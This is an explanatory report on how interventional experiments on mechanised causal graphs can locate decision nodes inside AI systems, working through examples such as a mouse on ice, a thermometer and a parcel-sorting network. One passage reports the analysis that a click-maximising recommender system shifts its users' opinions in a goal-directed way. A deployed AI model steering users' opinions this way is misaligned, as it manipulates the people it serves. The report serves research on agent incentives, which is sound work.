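# Internal activations and subnetworks as decision nodes in causal models of AI agents

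## What is a decision node, and how could an experiment find one?

A causal model of an AI agent is a diagram, backed by probabilities or equations, that shows what the agent observes, what it chooses, what results from the choice, and what the choice is meant to achieve. AI safety researchers use these models to work out which incentives a design creates, sometimes before the system is trained. The models combine two older tools, the causal graphs that Judea Pearl and others developed for reasoning about cause and effect, and the influence diagrams that decision analysts use to represent choices under uncertainty.

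Every causal model of an agent has at least one decision node, which represents the agent's choice. When the agent is a neural network, modellers usually put that node at the network's output, such as the move a game-playing program makes, the article a recommender system shows, or the sentence a language model writes, but the mathematics doesn't require this. A network computes many intermediate values between input and output, and one of them might already determine the output. If so, we can ask whether the decision node belongs on that value instead, what test could show that it does, and whether moving the node there would change a judgement about what the system intends.

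### Causal graphs and the three kinds of node

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its children are the variables its own arrows point to. In a structural causal model, each variable also has an equation that determines its value from its parents' values and random noise from outside the model.

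The arrows are causal because they describe how variables respond to interventions. A hard intervention, which Pearl writes do(Y = y), forces a variable to a value and cuts the arrows into it, so it can affect variables downstream but not upstream. A soft intervention replaces the rule by which a variable depends on its parents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between observing and forcing a variable with a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and may go to university, which is more of a burden for a lazy worker. A firm's automated hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. If hard workers go to university more often, a degree is evidence that the worker is hard-working, but a degree forced on the worker by an intervention is not evidence of temperament.

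The same example contains all three kinds of node. Temperament is a chance node, set by a fixed process rather than chosen by an agent. University and the job offer are decision nodes. A decision node has no equation. The arrows into it show what information the agent has when choosing, and the agent supplies a decision rule, which assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to everything the agent might observe. The two payoffs are utility nodes, the variables that the worker and the firm care about for their own sake, and each looks for the decision rule that maximizes its own expected payoff. By convention, chance nodes are drawn as circles, decision nodes as squares and utility nodes as diamonds. Hammond and colleagues call the whole model a causal game. The diagram without the numbers is a game graph, even if there is only one agent.

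A decision node is a variable whose rule an agent chooses for its effect on something downstream. For a number inside a machine to qualify, somebody or something has to select its rule, and that selection has to depend on what the variable goes on to cause.

### Why the output may be the wrong place to look

A neural network computes its output in steps. Each step produces activations, which are numbers or vectors that later steps use as inputs. A subnetwork is a subset of the network's units and connections treated as a single component. The readout of a particular activation is the part of the network that turns it into the output.

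The output is a convenient place to put the decision because it is easy to record and overwrite, and it is where the system acts on the world. But an agent's choice can be separate from the action that reaches the world, as when a chess player settles on a move before reaching for the piece. Published causal models already allow for this separation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses a setting, due to Langlois and Everitt, in which a human can override an agent's decision before it reaches the environment. The paper's graph has a decision node for what the agent chose and, downstream of it, a chance node for the action that takes effect.

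The later layers of a network might only carry out a choice made in an earlier activation, as a chess player's wrist carries out the player's chosen move, or they might do most of the choosing themselves. Coming early and predicting the output are not enough to make an activation a decision, so some other criterion is needed. The input comes first and, in a deterministic network, completely determines the output, but it is not the network's choice.

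### Adaptation as the mark of an agent

Kenton and colleagues start from Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's outputs. A firm sets a price because it expects the price to bring in profit, so it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would stay that size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore informally define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world in a different way.

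Kenton and colleagues also use the rock to criticise an earlier formal definition by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by supposing that it optimises some objective. They object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so an accidentally optimal rock may count as an agent. They also object that it does not work for a system that makes one binary choice, because the description of such a policy is already too short to compress. A test of adaptation avoids both problems, but it requires finding out what the system would do in a world that worked differently, which means changing how the world works and letting the system respond.

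### Mechanism variables

A graph that can describe such experiments must include variables for how the world works. Each ordinary, or object-level, variable V therefore has a companion Ṽ, its mechanism variable, which fixes how V depends on its parents. The mechanism is a set of probabilities for a chance variable and a decision rule for a decision. The resulting mechanised causal graph has arrows among the object-level variables, one arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and arrows among the mechanisms. The construction comes from the mechanised games of Hammond and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues' only change was to remove the labels for decisions and utilities, because the experiment is supposed to discover them.

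Decision rules can influence one another, although much causal research assumes that there are no arrows between mechanisms. The law relating air temperature to altitude, for example, is the same whether a country is flat or mountainous. But a worker who learns that firms have stopped looking at degrees has a reason to reconsider university, so the firm's rule influences the worker's. The worker's rule also influences the firm's, so the framework allows loops among mechanisms but forbids them among object-level variables.

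An object-level intervention changes the value of a variable after all the rules are in place. A mechanism intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes, and any agent in the system can take that change into account before settling on a rule. Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions. Suppose that a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm does not know about the lottery, its hiring system treats a degree as it did before. If the firm does know, a degree no longer indicates whether a worker is hard-working, and when half of all workers are hard-working the firm does best to offer everyone a job. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff and studying subtracts 1 or 2, depending on temperament, so the worker's expected payoff is then 4.25. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extended the scheme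 to interventions that some agents can see and others cannot.

In Kenton and colleagues' setup, a system faces the same situation repeatedly and learns only from earlier rounds, so an experimenter can make changes that it can adapt to. A change that holds in every round is a mechanism intervention, since the system has time to learn about it. An object-level intervention is a change in a single round after learning has settled, which the system has had no chance to learn about. To measure a decision rule, the experimenter watches many rounds after learning has settled and records what the system does in each situation. Kenton and colleagues note that complete precision would take infinitely many rounds.

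An appendix to the paper uses a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and collects a reward, to show how the arrows among mechanisms emerge from this picture. In a graph of two rounds, the policy in round two depends on the option and the reward of round one, and that reward depends on its own mechanism, the payout probabilities. Leaving the option and the reward of round one out of the graph turns the path through them into a direct arrow from the payout mechanism of round one to the policy of round two. The appendix then merges the rounds, so that observing a merged mechanism means observing it in round two, and intervening on it means setting it in both. The merged graph has an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy. This arrow represents the effect of earlier rounds on later choices, although it seems to point backwards in time because the reward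 in each round comes after the choice.

Ryan Carey questioned the division into two levels in a comment on the forum post that announced the paper, zac_kenton (2022), *Discovering Agents*. He wrote that the definition works well on graphs whose variables divide neatly into object-level and mechanism, but that a physical system does not come with such a division, and he asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author replied that the appendix on repeated games yields a natural division, provided one knows the object-level variables. This answers half of the objection but leaves open how to pick those variables. The division is easier to draw in a neural network than in a spinal cord, because a network's activations change with every input while the weights that produce them stay fixed between training updates.

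### From experiments to a labelled graph

The method consists of two algorithms. Algorithm 1 takes the results of interventions on all object-level and mechanism variables and returns a mechanised causal graph with some arrows marked. Algorithm 2 turns that graph into a game graph.

Algorithm 1 begins with what Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out causal discovery, which tests every ordered pair of variables (W, V) for an arrow from W to V. The algorithm holds all other variables fixed, both object-level variables and mechanisms, then sets W to two different values in turn and compares the resulting distributions of V. If the distributions differ, there is an arrow from W to V, because W could not have influenced V through any other variable. If they do not differ, the algorithm tries other values of W and other settings of the remaining variables, and it concludes that there is no arrow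 only if no combination changes the distribution of V. The result must have the structure of a mechanised graph, in which exactly one mechanism points at each object-level variable and no object-level variable points at a mechanism. Otherwise the algorithm stops with an error.

This procedure requires many experiments. In the comment thread under *Discovering Agents*, one author estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but added that he had not considered the matter in great detail. The number of pairs of variables does grow at that rate, but for each pair the procedure as written may have to go through every setting of all the other variables, and the number of those settings grows exponentially. *Discovering Agents* mentions that more efficient discovery algorithms exist under further assumptions.

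The rest of Algorithm 1 determines which arrows among mechanisms are terminal. To cut a variable off from its parents without hiding the cut from the agent, it uses a structural mechanism intervention, which changes the variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its parents. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it passes two tests.

1. Cut the children of W off from W. The mechanism Ṽ must still respond to W̃, under at least one way of making the cut.
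2. Cut the children of V off from V. The mechanism Ṽ must no longer respond to W̃, whichever way one makes the cut.

Cutting off the effects of W shows whether an agent values W for its own sake or only as a means to something else. If the agent still adjusts its rule to changes in W, it values W for its own sake. Cutting off the effects of V shows whether the agent's response has a purpose. An agent that chose its rule in order to bring something about has no reason to change it when V no longer affects anything.

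*Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a summary for general readers by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), describes a terminal edge by the test on W alone. An example in the full paper shows why the test on V is also needed. A recommender system maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If engineers fit that model to past user data, a change in how users' opinions respond to recommended content changes the prediction rule, so an arrow runs from the mechanism for users' opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. The test on V keeps the predicted clicks from being wrongly classed as a decision. They have no children in the graph, so there is nothing to cut, the response persists, and the arrow does not count as terminal. Everitt and colleagues (2021) had argued from the game graph that such a system has no incentive to shift its users' opinions. In the mechanised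 graph, however, a path runs from how users' opinions shift, through the prediction rule, to the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that under this reading the system does influence its users in a goal-directed way.

For each terminal edge from W̃ to Ṽ, Algorithm 2 labels V a decision and W a utility. It labels every other variable a chance node and leaves the object-level arrows unchanged. It then gives the same colour to decisions and utilities connected by a chain of terminal edges, with each colour representing one agent. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, with no arrows among the mechanisms, the resulting graph has no decisions, utilities or agents.

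A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, deriving the mechanised graph from a game graph, so researchers can use it to predict the experiment's result without running it. Under the assumptions set out below, the mechanism of an agent's utility U has a terminal edge to the rule of the agent's decision D exactly when a directed path leads from D to U without passing through another of that agent's utilities.

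### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right, and this choice is D. Because the floor is icy, the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. X is the square where it ends up. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The object-level graph is the chain D → X → U.

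The paper states where the best choice changes but omits the expected values, which take only a line each to calculate. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead.

Value of choosing right = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Value of choosing left = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

With the numbers above, choosing right is worth 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70 and choosing left is worth 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30. The difference, right minus left, simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are on the same side of 0.5 and negative when they are on opposite sides. The mouse's best choice therefore flips when exactly one of them crosses 0.5.

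| p (ice) | q (cheese) | Value of right | Value of left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

When we apply Algorithm 1 to this example, the mechanisms are the behaviour of the ice (X̃), the placing of the cheese (Ũ) and the mouse's decision rule (D̃). If the cheese stays at q = 0.9 and the ice changes from p = 0.75 to p = 0.25, the mouse switches from right to left once it has learned that it mostly slides the wrong way, so there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃. If the ice stays at p = 0.75 and the cheese changes from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1, the mouse also switches, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. Changing the ice from p = 0.75 to p = 0.60 doesn't change the mouse's choice, but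 the arrow from X̃ to D̃ remains because one pair of values that makes a difference is enough.

In the reverse direction, training the mouse always to go left doesn't change how slippery the ice is or where the cheese is. At the object level, D influences X and X influences U, but there is no arrow from D to U, because once the mouse is in a given square, the direction it intended to go doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. With the three arrows from the mechanisms to their own variables, the graph has seven arrows among thirty ordered pairs.

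Of the two arrows into D̃, the one from the ice is not terminal, because the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. An experiment could show this by cutting U, the only child of X, off from X, for instance by feeding the mouse no matter which square it is in. Both directions would then be worth the same, so the mouse would have no reason to change its rule when the ice changes, and the arrow would disappear.

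The arrow from the cheese, by contrast, is terminal. U has no children to cut it off from, so the mouse still responds to where the cheese is placed. The next test cuts X off from D, so that the ice carries the mouse to the right-hand square whatever it chooses. The mouse then gets the cheese with probability q regardless of its choice. Moving the cheese changes how often the mouse eats but gives it no reason to choose differently, so the response disappears, as it should for a terminal edge. Algorithm 2 then labels D the decision, U the utility and X a chance node. Because a terminal edge joins D and U, both get the same colour, which means there is one agent, the mouse.

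### What the guarantee rests on

This mouse is an ideal learner in a world that the experimenter can rearrange at will. Kenton and colleagues state what their proof needs in five assumptions. In plain words:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions and utilities hang together through directed paths from the former to the latter, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent responds by choosing what maximises its expected utility, in every situation that could arise and given the rules of the other agents.
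3. When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always takes the one that comes first in a fixed order. It never switches for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can impose on any variable any deterministic dependence on its parents, or any constant value if it has none.

According to Theorem 1, if a system satisfies all five, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns its true game graph, including the arrows, labels and colours.

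The argument that no decision goes undetected also describes an experiment. Suppose there is a directed path from a decision D to one of the agent's utilities U. Under the fifth assumption, the experimenter can make each variable along the path copy the one before it, so that U is 1 when D is 1 and 0 when D is 0. Under the second assumption, the agent then sets D to 1. If the experimenter inverts the rule at U, the agent sets D to 0. This shows that Ũ influences D̃, and the influence does not depend on anything downstream of U. The experimenter next cuts D off from its children. All decision rules are now equally good, and under the third assumption the agent keeps the same one however U behaves. Together, these results show that the edge from Ũ to D̃ is terminal.

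The argument that nothing else is labelled a decision is much shorter, because it appeals directly to the fourth assumption. The experiment therefore does not rule out false positives by itself. The modeller must assume beforehand that no chance variable in the system has a mechanism that behaves like a decision rule. This assumption is safe for ice and cheese, but much less safe for the parts of a trained network, because the same training process has shaped them all towards the same end.

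Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption restrictive and the others more benign. They give two cases in which the first assumption fails. When a human and a robot assistant share one utility, the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. When an agent's decision affects its own utility only through another agent's reaction to its decision rule, the method fails to identify that agent and labels both its decision and its utility as chance nodes.

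The third assumption is more doubtful than they allow. A mouse might turn towards the smell of cheese out of habit, even on ice that always carries it to the right. Its rule would then still respond to where the cheese is placed after the experimenter has cut off all effects of its choice. Under Algorithm 1 as written, the edge would lose its terminal mark, and since the mouse has no other terminal edge, it would no longer count as an agent in the game graph. A mouse that stopped responding to the cheese once its choice had no effect would pass the same test. Systems that learn from experience may well keep such habits after they stop being useful.

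Far weaker conditions suffice if one can live with false positives. Algorithm 2 will still identify a decision D provided that:

- the graph includes a utility that D serves, or at least some variable on the way from D to that utility;
- that variable is important enough to the agent for its mechanism to shape the agent's behaviour;
- the experimenter has mechanism interventions that change which policy is best;
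- the experimenter carries them out in such a way that the policy can respond.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook and hard to meet for a network whose weights no longer change. The first matters because the same variable can be a decision in one graph and something else in another, depending on what the modeller includes. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) therefore word their claim more cautiously in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* than they did in 2022, saying that the algorithm discovers the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". In the discussion under *Discovering Agents*, a co-author went further and played down the practical use. He wrote that no algorithm yet lists all the agents in an environment, and that the experiment is valuable mainly because somebody could run it in principle, which gives the concepts a concrete basis.

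### A network with one activation in view

The paper does not discuss neural activations. Applying its method inside a network requires a graph with an internal variable, and a chain of five nodes is enough. For example, a network might sort parcels, some fragile and some sturdy. The input S is a camera image of the parcel. H is a single internal activation, which the network computes from the image. The output A is a command to send the parcel left or right. X is the belt the parcel lands on, which is usually but not always the one in the command. U is 1 if that belt suits the parcel and 0 otherwise.

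The arrows run S → H → A → X → U, and another runs from S to U because the suitable belt depends on the parcel. Without that arrow, one fixed command would suffice for every parcel, and the network would not need the camera.

Each of the five variables has a mechanism. S̃ is the mix of fragile and sturdy parcels that arrive, X̃ is the reliability of the conveyor, and Ũ is the rule for which belt suits which parcel. The other two mechanisms are parts of the network. H̃ computes the activation from the image, and Ã, the readout, computes the command from the activation. The usual convention leaves H out and treats the whole path from image to command as one decision rule. Including H in the graph splits that rule into two mechanisms, H̃ followed by Ã.

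## How do the labels change when an internal activation is added to the graph?

With H in the graph, Algorithm 1 has two parts of the network to test instead of one, and Algorithm 2 may label H, A or both as decisions. The result depends on which parts of the network can adapt and on which other variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues accept the second dependence, since they use "decision", "utility" and "chance" to describe a variable's role relative to the rest of the model. Under their rules for omissions, if a model leaves out a utility but keeps its parents, the parents become utilities, and if it leaves out a decision but keeps its children, the children become decisions.

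### One thermometer in three graphs

An appendix to *Discovering Agents* illustrates these rules with a thermometer example. B is the blueprint, T is the thermometer a workshop builds from it, and C is whether the thermometer reads correctly.

The first modeller draws all three variables, as B → T → C. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop read blueprints by a different convention (a change in T̃) or if people measured temperature on another scale (a change in C̃). The arrow from C̃ to B̃ is terminal, but the one from T̃ is not, because the workshop's convention matters to the designer only through its effect on the readings. B is therefore a decision node, C a utility node and T a chance node.

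The second modeller leaves out the blueprint and draws T → C. A change of scale now leads to a different thermometer, so an arrow runs from C̃ to T̃, and T becomes a decision. The first graph has no such arrow. The two graphs are consistent because T̃ stands for something different in each. With the blueprint in the graph, T̃ is how the workshop turns a given blueprint into a thermometer, which doesn't depend on the scale people use. Without the blueprint, T has no parents, and T̃ is the probability of each kind of thermometer. That probability depends on the designer's choices as well as the workshop's habits, so it changes with the scale.

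The third modeller leaves out the readings and draws B → T. T̃ is the workshop's way of reading blueprints, as in the first graph. In the first graph, an experimenter could show that the designer cared about T only as a means by cutting C off from T. In the third graph, T has no children to cut off, so the arrow from T̃ to B̃ counts as terminal and T becomes a utility.

The same thermometer can thus be labelled a chance node, a decision or a utility, and Kenton and colleagues find none of these labels unreasonable. The decision label fits because somebody decided to produce that kind of thermometer, and the utility label fits because the designer aimed to get it built.

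### The parcel sorter with its activation in view

Kenton and colleagues do not apply their rules to the inside of a network. The labels below for the parcel sorter are this report's own application of their definitions, not published results.

Let S, H and A be bits. S is 1 for a fragile parcel and 0 for a sturdy one, and each kind arrives half the time. X equals A with probability p and is the opposite of A otherwise. U is 1 if X equals S and 0 otherwise, so fragile parcels belong on belt 1 and sturdy ones on belt 0. One part of the network computes H from S, and the readout computes A from H. Each part can follow one of four deterministic rules: copy its input, invert it, always give 0, or always give 1. The expected utility is p if A always equals S, 1 − p if A is always the opposite of S, and 0.5 if either part ignores its input, because A then doesn't depend on S.

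| First part | Readout | Expected utility at p = 0.9 | Expected utility at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | copy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| invert | invert | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| copy | invert | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| invert | copy | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| constant | any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| any | constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first case, both parts can adapt, meaning that retraining or some other process would give each a new rule if the world changed. The experimenter holds the readout at "copy" and moves p from 0.9 to 0.1, which means the conveyor now usually does the opposite of the command. The best rule for the first part switches from "copy" to "invert", so there is an arrow from X̃ to H̃. If the experimenter instead holds the first part at "copy" and makes the same change to p, the readout's best rule switches, so there is also an arrow from X̃ to Ã.

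The experimenter has to hold one part fixed because, if both are free, only one of them needs to change. If both invert, the inversions cancel and the expected utility stays at 0.1. Someone who only watched the network adjust to the new conveyor might see a change in the readout alone and conclude that the decision was there. Algorithm 1 avoids this mistake by testing each mechanism with all the others fixed.

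Moving p shows adaptation but is not enough for a label, because the arrows from X̃, like the arrow from the ice in the mouse example, disappear once U no longer depends on its parents. The label depends instead on the arrows from Ũ. Suppose the two belts exchange roles, so that U is 1 when X differs from S. At p = 0.9, with the readout held at "copy", the first part switches to "invert". This response passes the first test because U has no children to cut off. For the second test, the experimenter cuts A off from H by imposing a readout that always gives 0. All four rules for H are then equally good, so the first part keeps whichever comes first in its fixed order and no longer responds to Ũ. The arrow from Ũ to H̃ is therefore terminal.

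The readout passes the same two tests. With the first part held at "copy", the readout responds when the belts swap roles, and it stops responding once the conveyor carries every parcel to belt 1 regardless of the command. H and A are therefore both decisions, and U is the utility of both.

None of the remaining arrows is terminal. The two parts respond to each other's rules because if one inverts its rule, the other must invert its own. H̃ stops responding to Ã once X no longer depends on A. To cut the effects of H, the experimenter has to set the readout by hand, so Ã can no longer respond to H̃. The readout may also respond to the mix of parcels. For example, if H carries no information and most parcels are fragile, the best command is the one that suits fragile parcels. That response disappears when the experimenter cuts U off from its parents.

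Since terminal arrows join both decisions to U, Algorithm 2 gives them the same colour and counts one agent. The shared colour does not establish that they are one agent, because the method also merges separate agents that share a utility, as it does with the human and the robot assistant. The two parts could equally be a team, in which one member sees the parcel and sends a one-bit message to another who cannot see it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that future work might separate such agents using a condition called sufficient recall, which holds if the arrows among an agent's own decision rules form no loop. Arrows run both ways between H̃ and Ã, so a single agent that owned both would fail the condition, which suggests a team of two. If the readout also had direct access to the camera image, the arrow from H̃ to Ã would disappear and the condition would hold.

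Now suppose the readout is fixed, perhaps because an engineer wrote it by hand, and only the first part adapts. No arrows lead into Ã, so A is a chance node. H̃ still responds to Ũ, but stops responding when A no longer depends on H, so H is the only decision. The readout now has the same role as the conveyor. It never changes by itself, but the experimenter must still be able to replace it because the second test cuts A off from H.

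If instead the first part is fixed and only the readout adapts, no arrows lead into H̃, so H is a chance node, like a sensor reading that the readout uses. Ã still responds to Ũ and stops responding when X no longer depends on A, so A is the only decision.

The labels shift again when the modeller leaves a variable out. Without H, the graph is S → A → X → U, with the extra arrow from S to U. Ã now covers the whole path from image to command instead of only the readout, so it adapts if either part does, and A is a decision in all three cases. When only the first part adapts, the graph with H makes H a decision and A a chance node, while the graph without H makes A a decision, although the network is the same.

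Without A, the graph is S → H → X → U, again with an arrow from S to U, and X̃ now consists of the readout followed by the conveyor. If the readout is fixed, H is the only decision. If the readout adapts, X also becomes a decision, because the children of an omitted decision become decisions. The decision label is then on the belt where the parcel ends up, which is outside the network. Changing p would not reveal that the readout adapts, because a readout that copies H when p = 0.9 and inverts it when p = 0.1 makes X equal H with probability 0.9 in both cases, leaving the combined mechanism unchanged. Exchanging the roles of the belts does reveal it, because the readout then switches while the conveyor stays the same.

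| Variables in the graph | Both parts adapt | Only the first part adapts | Only the readout adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, H, A, X, U | H and A | H | A |
| S, A, X, U | A | A | A |
| S, H, X, U | H and X | H | X |
| S, X, U | X | X | X |
| S, H, A | H | H | none |

The cells list the decisions. U is the utility in the first four rows.

### Sampling a token

A language model's final layer produces a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one), and a separate step then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If H is the list of probabilities and A is the token, that step is the readout. It is ordinary code that would draw the same way even if the resulting text had different effects. By the working above, the probabilities are therefore the decision and the token is a chance node, provided that whatever sets the network's weights can respond to the consequences.

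In the parcel sorter, a random step of this kind makes the conveyor less reliable. Suppose the sampler flips H to the opposite command one time in five. At p = 0.9, the parcel lands on the belt that H indicates with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At p = 0.1, this probability is 0.26, so the first part does best to invert, which brings the chance of a suitable belt back to 0.74, while the sampler behaves the same way in both cases.

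A modeller who leaves out the probabilities is right to label the token a decision, because the token's mechanism then includes both the network and the sampler. The larger graph is useful because it separates what the network computed from the randomness of sampling. Neither graph makes the sampler an agent. The sampler would count as adaptive only if somebody tuned it for its effects, for instance by lowering the randomness whenever the text went wrong. The token would then be a decision in both graphs.

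### Does agency survive coarse-graining?

In the forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a co-author suggested that one could coarse-grain the system to reduce the number of variables. He had no results on the effects of doing this, but he expected it to preserve whether any agency is present, but not the exact number of agents or which variables are labelled as decisions and utilities.

He used the thermometer to illustrate the change in labels, and the paper's analysis of an actor-critic system to illustrate the change in the number of agents. In this common design for programs that learn from rewards, an actor picks an action and a critic estimates the reward that each action would bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's objective as choosing the action with the highest estimate, and the critic's as matching its estimate to the reward that follows. The detailed graph has two agents,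 while a coarser graph with only some of the variables has one. They regard both graphs as accurate.

The paper rejects a third graph, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is a chance node, because it wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. So although the labels depend on which variables are chosen, the experiments determine the labels once that choice is made.

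In the parcel sorter example, the co-author's expectation holds for the first four rows of the table. Each of those graphs contains a decision if at least one part of the network adapts, and otherwise none does. The labelled decision moves from H to A to X, as he predicted. The example cannot show a change in the number of agents, because the method merges everything that shares a utility.

The fifth row is a counterexample. It describes the network S → H → A without the conveyor or the result. If the first part adapts, the experimenter still finds that H̃ responds to changes in the readout. A has no children in this graph, so the arrow from Ã to H̃ counts as terminal, and the method labels H a decision and the command A a utility, much as the third modeller did with the thermometer. But if only the readout adapts, the method finds no agent. The readout's response to the mix of parcels has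 no downstream effect that the experimenter could cut, so the second test cannot show that the response has a purpose.

Putting X back into the graph is enough to restore the decision. In S → H → A → X, a readout that adapts makes A a decision again, with X as a utility in place of the missing U. S becomes a utility too, because the mix of parcels still affects how a readout with no access to them should adapt. So in this example, the coarse-grained graph still shows an agent if it keeps something that the adapting part affects. That agrees with the first of the weaker conditions that Kenton and colleagues set for finding a decision. Their paper is more guarded than the forum comment, and warns that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether the method discovers agents at all. This matters for research on activations, because a graph of only activations may leave out the outcome that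 the last adapting part adapts to influence.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a more general conclusion from the same remarks about the choice of variables. They start from an account of agency, due largely to Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each requirement depends on a prior commitment that the observer could have made differently, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work.

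Their claim about the source of action, which rests on Kenton and colleagues, is that in some cases two choices of variables are both plausible, but one identifies an agent and the other refutes its presence. The thermometer is not such a case, because all three of its graphs contain an agent. The parcel sorter comes close when only the readout adapts, since the full graph has an agent and the graph of S, H and A has none. But "refutes" seems too strong for the second graph. Leaving out everything downstream of the readout removes the means of finding a purpose in its responses, but does not show that they lack one.

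The rows of the table are choices the modeller makes, while the columns are facts about which parts of the machine would get a new rule if the belts exchanged roles. Redrawing the graph doesn't change these facts, and someone who knows the column can work out the labels in every row. But how the network is divided into parts still depends on the choice of H.

Abel and colleagues' claim about boundaries is directly relevant to this division and comes partly from Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). As they describe Jiang's work, the boundary of a learning program built on a neural network could enclose the random-number generator and every layer, or only the last few layers. Jiang's paper considers programs that play video games, which often shrink the screen image before the network processes it. The shrinking can count as part of the agent or part of its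 environment. The optimal value function, which gives the expected reward from each action under the best play, generally differs between the two descriptions.

Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations and a single available action, which gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. A program that cannot tell the situations apart predicts 0.5 in both. If we attribute this failure to the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the prediction is wrong each time. If we attribute it to the environment, there is only one situation with a random reward, and 0.5 is exactly right. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, although the program and its rewards are the same. Jiang therefore constructed an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees don't depend on where the boundary between agent and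 environment is drawn. This is a more useful response to frame-dependence than accepting every frame as equally good, and the columns of the parcel table are a modest attempt to do the same.

The claim about goals is harder to carry over. Abel and colleagues point out that any system can be described as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. They also note that behaviour observed without intervention fits more than one goal. But Kenton and colleagues' method uses interventions. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees would stay there even if the heater began to cool the room, so by this test it has no goal.

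Their claim about adaptation is stronger. A fixed policy that maps each situation to an action is adaptive if only its output has to change, but not if the policy itself has to change. H varies with every parcel even if the network is never retrained. Kenton and colleagues require a mechanism to change in response to another mechanism. This is a sensible choice, but it is still a commitment, and it creates the asymmetry between agent and world in *Discovering Agents*. A definition based only on the signals exchanged between agent and world has no such asymmetry. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that, under its definitions, swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

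The only direct reply to Abel and colleagues found so far is a footnote in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026). The footnote objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This identifies a drawback of the view but does not show that the view is false. The paper instead sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems transform their input by a fixed rule, and Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not sufficient for agency.

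This probably doesn't escape the problem. A system belongs to the highest class of any process it contains, so its class depends on where one draws its boundary. For example, a network with frozen weights applies a fixed rule, but if the system also includes the training process, its rule changes. The examples are inconsistent too. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, in Class II.

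Other authors want the frame to come from the system itself. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, holds that the reality of agents depends on a perspective, but not an external one. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) criticizes approaches that interpret a system from outside, because their verdict may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

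Horibe and Suzuki (2025) make the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Agency at the Interface*, which cites Kenton and colleagues but does not discuss Abel and colleagues. They distinguish coarse-graining that an observer applies from coarse-graining that a system carries out by its own workings. Their examples of the latter include cell signalling, where the rules of interaction determine which molecular differences have any effect, and the compressed internal code that some neural networks compute from their input. For the parcel sorter, this idea would favour an H that keeps only the activation differences that the readout responds to. That would make the choice of H less arbitrary, although Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge that observers still have to discover such variables.

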